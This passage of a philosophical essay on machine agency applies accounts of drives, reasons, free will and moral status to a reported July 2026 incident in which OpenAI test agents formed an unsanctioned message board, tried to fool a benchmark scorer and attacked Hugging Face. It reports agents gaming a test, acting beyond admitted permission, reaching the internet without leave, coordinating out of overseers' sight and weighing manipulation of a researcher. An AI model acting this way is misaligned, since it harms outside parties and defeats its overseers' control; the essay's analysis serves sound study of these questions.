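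The last step does seem different in kind for a machine with a single drive. The Playground robot could compare biting with looking by the progress each brought, but it had no way to judge whether progress was worth having. A child has other motives, and may still want a blanket at bedtime after learning all there is to learn about it. Oudeyer and colleagues themselves do not think that learning progress could be the only drive behind children's development.

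The difference is more gradual when a robot has several drives. Oudeyer and colleagues mention that a robot could add up different rewards, each with its own weight. Suppose a designer gives learning a weight of 0.7 and a charged battery 0.3, and the robot keeps exploring until its battery is flat. If it could detect this and lower the weight on learning, it would be using one motive to correct another. The reluctant smoker does something similar when she judges her craving by her concern for her health, which she probably didn't choose either.

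None of the robots described here revised its drive in this way. The juggling agent on the island perhaps came closest, but it changed the standard for one game, not what led it to set itself games. Its notes changed without altering the underlying language model.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* proposes an architecture in which a system could select a new purpose for itself. It would limit which purposes are allowed but not determine which one the system adopts. But the selection looks like a lottery if nothing in the system favours one allowed purpose over another. If something does, that preference is the real drive, and it came from somewhere other than the selection.

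The best solution is to let the system question each of its preferences in turn, using the others, so that it can revise any of them. People can't do more than this, since nobody can choose all their motives from scratch. Infants and animals do less and still act, so revising one's drives, like reflecting on one's reasons, is at most a requirement for governing oneself, not for acting.

Engineers also have little reason to build a robot that could reconsider its purposes. According to *From Language to Drives* (2026), in most robots that learn through curiosity, designers either fix the high-level purposes or supply them in a structured form. Van Lier and colleagues point out that people mostly develop robots for a specific purpose, and an owner who bought one for housework would not want it to reconsider whether housework was worth doing.

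## Language models that operate software and robots

R-Max, the program that searches ahead through its own tables, picks a route because the expected reward is higher, but it can't put that consideration into words or compare it with a reason for staying where it is. Programs built on large language models can write out considerations for and against a step before they take it, so there is a stronger case that they act for reasons than there was for any earlier machine. It is harder to decide whether those reasons are their own. An incident in July 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left an unusually detailed record that is relevant to both questions.

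### A loop around a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. By itself, this process only produces more text.

Engineers make a language-model agent by running the model in a loop. The model receives text describing the task and the tools it can use, then writes some reasoning followed by a command. Another program carries out the command, and the result is added to the text before the model writes its next step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or uses up its budget.

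Suppose someone asks such an agent to book a cheap flight to Lisbon. It writes a search, and the program returns a list of flights. It writes a command to book the cheapest one, receives a message that the flight is full, and tries the next. Like the torpedo, the agent can use each result to correct its next step. But the torpedo could correct only its course, and the agent can respond to anything a text can describe, such as the customer's dislike of early starts.

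The same loop can run a robot if the commands go to motors and the results come from cameras or other sensors. The simulated arm that Zhang and colleagues let play worked roughly this way, and even after playing it failed in more than half of its attempts at unfamiliar tasks. Agents that operate only software don't have to handle physical objects, and some have done far more than their makers intended.

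### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products. In each task, an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not let anyone in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed were among those 198.

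On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages, and it left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the records, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

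The agents mostly asked questions at first, but later they mostly shared discoveries, especially ways to cheat, and divided up the work. While it was active, one agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking in. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI's version did not include it, so they could have passed by handing in the flag.

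The attack grew out of this effort. On 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face and another posted it on the board. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours quickly joined in. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system tag the reasons that 100 agents wrote down around the time they joined:

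| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

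The researchers had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they could not check these tags carefully and relied on AI systems for much of their other analysis too. The main finding probably holds, because the gap between 97 and 21 is large, but the order of the middle rows is less certain.

The transcripts show that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to do harm, but many of them wrote that they did not have permission to attack Hugging Face. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At the end of July, before this investigation was finished, Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI was just completing a task and didn't know it was hacking. The transcripts support only the first of those claims.

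A few agents held back. According to Redwood Research, one identified the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another decided not to interfere with running machines. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

### What "the agents did it" adds

OpenAI's software attacked Hugging Face. It had also caused an outage on 4 July, when heavy use by agents brought down the package store, apparently as a side effect. Both events fit the description "the company's software did it", but only the attack fits "the agents did it to find out how the scorer worked".

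The longer description also suggests that the attack would probably have stopped if someone had convinced the agents that the scorer checked only the flag, since most of them would then have had little reason to continue. A captain could predict the homing torpedo better from its mechanism than from what a rational pursuer would believe. These agents are easier to predict from their beliefs, because nobody can work out the next command from the billions of numbers in the network, whereas a false belief about the scorer explains days of otherwise pointless work.

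This doesn't yet show that the agents acted for the reasons they wrote down. A model trained on human writing will produce human-sounding justifications, which might have no influence on the command that follows. People also invent reasons after the fact. We need evidence that a different consideration would have led to different behaviour.

The transcripts contain two individual cases, not experiments, in which an agent's behaviour changed together with its written reasons. In the first, an agent found that it could send e-mail from a system the agents had broken into, and thought of asking a researcher for access to some data. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent seems to have dropped it. In the second case, a third agent had set a trap to learn about the scorer. It estimated that the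 trap would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might spoil the agent's own result in more than 20 per cent, and it removed the trap minutes before finishing.

The agent treated the estimate about the trap as counting against what it was about to do. In Sandis's terms, the estimate therefore seems to be a reason for which the agent acted, and not only a reason why it behaved as it did.

The aim of passing the test came from OpenAI, however. Helping one another is a better candidate for a reason of the agents' own, since nobody had asked them to do it. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. One agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated until the others persuaded it, then wrote "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI believes that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which models were supposed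 to work together. If so, the agents resembled the CoinRun program, which also kept doing what it had learned in training when nobody wanted it to. The fact that OpenAI didn't intend this aim is therefore not enough to show that it was the agents' own.

### A network, a run or a swarm

In 2024, Xabier Barandiaran, who co-wrote the 2009 conditions for agency, applied them to language models with Lola Almendros. They concluded that a language model lacks individuality, because its own activity doesn't produce or even affect it, and lacks normativity, because it doesn't generate its own goals. In their view, it only partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry, because it is not the lasting source of its exchanges with its surroundings.

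The incident weakens the last of these findings. After OpenAI launched them, the agents ran for days without anyone prompting each step and set up a channel that nobody had given them. Barandiaran and Almendros still have the better case on individuality. Hundreds of the agents were runs of the same network, and a network's numbers normally stay fixed during a test. Their tasks and the text they had built up distinguished one run from another. Agents with the same task called each other exact duplicates, and one running low on budget handed its notes to another that had more budget left.

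Some agents saved copies of their notes on the board in case a reset erased them. This is a little like self-maintenance, but it preserved only information. The run itself depended on computers and a budget that OpenAI supplied.

The individual may have been the whole swarm. It developed its own rules, with words for claiming, pausing or forbidding a job, and its messages drew in new agents that wrote more messages. But the swarm did not make its agents, just as a candle flame keeps burning by drawing in wax it did not make. The swarm was also not very unified, since agents ignored each other's requests and interfered with each other's work.

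Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, distinguish "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves, from "agentic" systems, which give the impression of agency. At present only organisms are agential, while language models with tools, memory and planning are agentic. Gardner and Baulin regard words such as "belief" and "goal" as glosses on operations with large tables of numbers, and worry that the glosses hide what the systems compute.

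The arithmetic is complete at its own level, but it doesn't show that a copy of the scorer from anywhere else would have served the agents just as well. The biological conditions are good grounds for denying that the agents were autonomous in the way living things are. They are weaker grounds for denying that the agents had reasons, unless only something that maintains itself can have reasons. A mathematician's reason for trying a particular proof, for example, has nothing to do with keeping herself alive.

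### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for anything. In simplified form, the argument is:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
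4. Language models have neither such states nor such an ability.
5. Therefore language models are not morally responsible.

The title refers to how a program picks the next token. The model gives each token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the usual formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The number *T*, called the temperature, controls how much chance there is. Suppose that an agent's next word could be "continue", "ask" or "stop", with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

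| Temperature | "continue" | "ask" | "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At temperatures close to 0, the program almost always picks "continue". Raising the temperature makes the agent less predictable but doesn't give it more freedom to choose. Keshet is therefore right that random selection is not choice.

But chance doesn't rule out choice either. Nerve cells also behave partly at random, and people still make decisions. If a language model chooses at all, we should look for the choice in what gave "continue" a higher score than "stop", such as an earlier statement that the task is impossible and that others are already attacking. Keshet replies that even models that write out their reasoning select by statistical patterns, without recognising reasons as reasons.

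Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks that arguments of this kind confuse what a model is trained to do with how it does it. If the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of the world, a functionalist can say that a system with such a model thinks. Keshet's account of training is also too narrow for this case, because it describes a model that learns by predicting text written by people, always continuing from their words rather than its own. OpenAI had also trained the main model in the attack by reinforcement learning, and found that some of its cheating had earned reward and so become more likely. This model therefore probably meets Butlin's conditions for being an agent.

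The claim about meaning is harder to test. Keshet compares language models to a thermometer that reads 22 degrees in a colder room, which is faulty rather than mistaken because its reading means something only to us. The agents' error about the scorer does not look like a fault, because their software was working normally and they drew a reasonable conclusion from a paper that did not describe OpenAI's version of the test. Keshet could answer that the conclusion was still a string of words that gets its meaning from people. However, it also directed what hundreds of agents did for days without anyone having to read it.

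Keshet's argument is strongest on commitment. One agent promised to carry out an experiment that would ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, and it eventually wrote "We'll honor," though the researchers were not sure that it did. This looks like a commitment, but taking responsibility for something also involves answering for it later. When a run ends, nothing is left that could answer for what it did. Another run of the same network could read the transcript and apologise, but it would not remember the act.

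Sekatskaya partly agrees. She reserves the term "genuine digital agents" for future systems with continuity over time and a stable personality. She counts current reasoning models only as "emergent agents", and only if they show self-preservation and at least a weak responsiveness to reasons. The incident is better evidence of responsiveness to reasons than of self-preservation, since some agents gave up their own runs to benefit others.

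Even if Keshet's argument succeeds, it is about responsibility, not action. A spider acts when it walks across its web, though nobody holds it responsible for where it goes.

### Free will as the best explanation

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a lower standard, under which something has free will if it meets three conditions: it acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it has more than one course of action open to it, and those states make the difference to what it does. Unlike a sleepwalker, a person signing a contract normally meets all three.

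To find out whether a machine meets the conditions, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it as meeting them. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but List treats success in explaining as evidence that the agency is real, not as all there is to agency. He compares this to the human sciences, where economists and historians explain people's actions by their choices and would have to give up most of their explanations if they treated people as drifting particles.

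List leaves open whether any current system has free will, but the incident seems to fit his conditions quite well. Beliefs and aims explain the attack better than any other available explanation. One agent stayed out, which shows that a run of one of these models could refuse, though that agent may have received different text or just had a different random draw. The false belief about the scorer made a difference, since the attack would have had little point without it.

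Compulsion is a more serious problem. List says that someone who acts from compulsion fails the test, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. An agent that writes that the attack is out of bounds and then carries on resembles the reluctant smoker. But the smoker acts intentionally, and if she could stop for a good enough reason, she has a strong habit, not a compulsion. The vetoed e-mail suggests that the agents could stop too, at least sometimes. To find out how often, researchers would have to put many copies of an agent in the same situation and vary the reasons to stop.

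### Five ratings for one incident

Dung would give the agents a profile instead of a single verdict. His account is older than the incident but easy to apply to it:

| Dimension | What earns a high rating | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Comparing possible outcomes, not just following habits | High: they changed methods and kept the aim of passing |
| Autonomy | Starting without a prompt and developing new goals | Mixed: OpenAI started them and set the task, but they took up other aims |
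| Efficacy | Changing the world without human help | High, though only through computers |
| Planning | Making plans over a long period | High: some projects lasted days, with the work shared out |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and endorsing or rejecting one's reasons | Unclear: they questioned their reasons, but this rarely changed what they did |

The table shows where the disagreement lies. Barandiaran and Almendros have doubts about the second row, and Keshet has doubts about the last. Few people have reason to dispute the third, since Hugging Face did lose control of some of its machines. The drawback of a profile is that it doesn't show what to do about the system. To decide that, we have to ask why we wanted a verdict.

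### Who answers for the attack

One reason to ask whether these systems act autonomously is to know whom to blame for what they do. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems only pursue purposes that people set, and that calling them agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and use them. The first claim doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident well, because nobody at OpenAI set the purpose of breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI itself wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". But a company could use that phrase as an excuse, which is the danger Rehak has in mind.

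In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with the outage in July did not realise how significant this was, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. If a dog gets out through a gate that its owner knew was broken and bites someone, the owner is responsible even though the dog did the biting. Keshet's conclusion that people and institutions remain responsible therefore doesn't depend on his claim that the models lack meaning and commitment, and is easier to defend.

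The verdict matters more for deciding what to repair. After the outage, OpenAI closed the route that some agents had used to gain extra privileges and rebuilt the package store, which erased the existing message board. By 8 July, other agents had found a different way to make one. When a machine breaks down, fixing a part is usually enough. But a system that pursues an aim may find another route when one is closed, so engineers also have to change the aim or make every route harder.

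Blaming the agents themselves would achieve little. OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights (the numbers that make up its network) to contain the model, not to punish it.

### Whether agency counts toward moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Dung suggests that agency might contribute to moral status. On some theories, it is good for someone to get what she wants even if she never feels satisfied, as when someone keeps a promise to her after her death. If the agents wanted something in that sense, thwarting them would matter morally, even if only slightly.

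Many people would reply that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. They can point out that bacteria pursue goals, yet people wash them off without hesitation. Someone who bases moral status on agency can require more than bacteria have, such as the ability to reflect on one's reasons. But newborn infants lack that ability and clearly have moral status, so reflective agency could be at most one basis for moral status among others.

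The transcripts also don't show whether the agents felt anything. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but a model trained on people's writing would produce such words whether or not it felt excited. Dung's definition of intentional agency deliberately doesn't require consciousness, so a high score on all five dimensions wouldn't show whether an agent feels anything.

It is also unclear whether the status would belong to each run or to the network. If it belongs to each run, then thousands of short-lived beings came and went in a week, and when one agent told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", the second agent had something to give up. If it belongs to the network, the end of a run may matter no more to it than the end of a conversation matters to a person, since the network can start another run.
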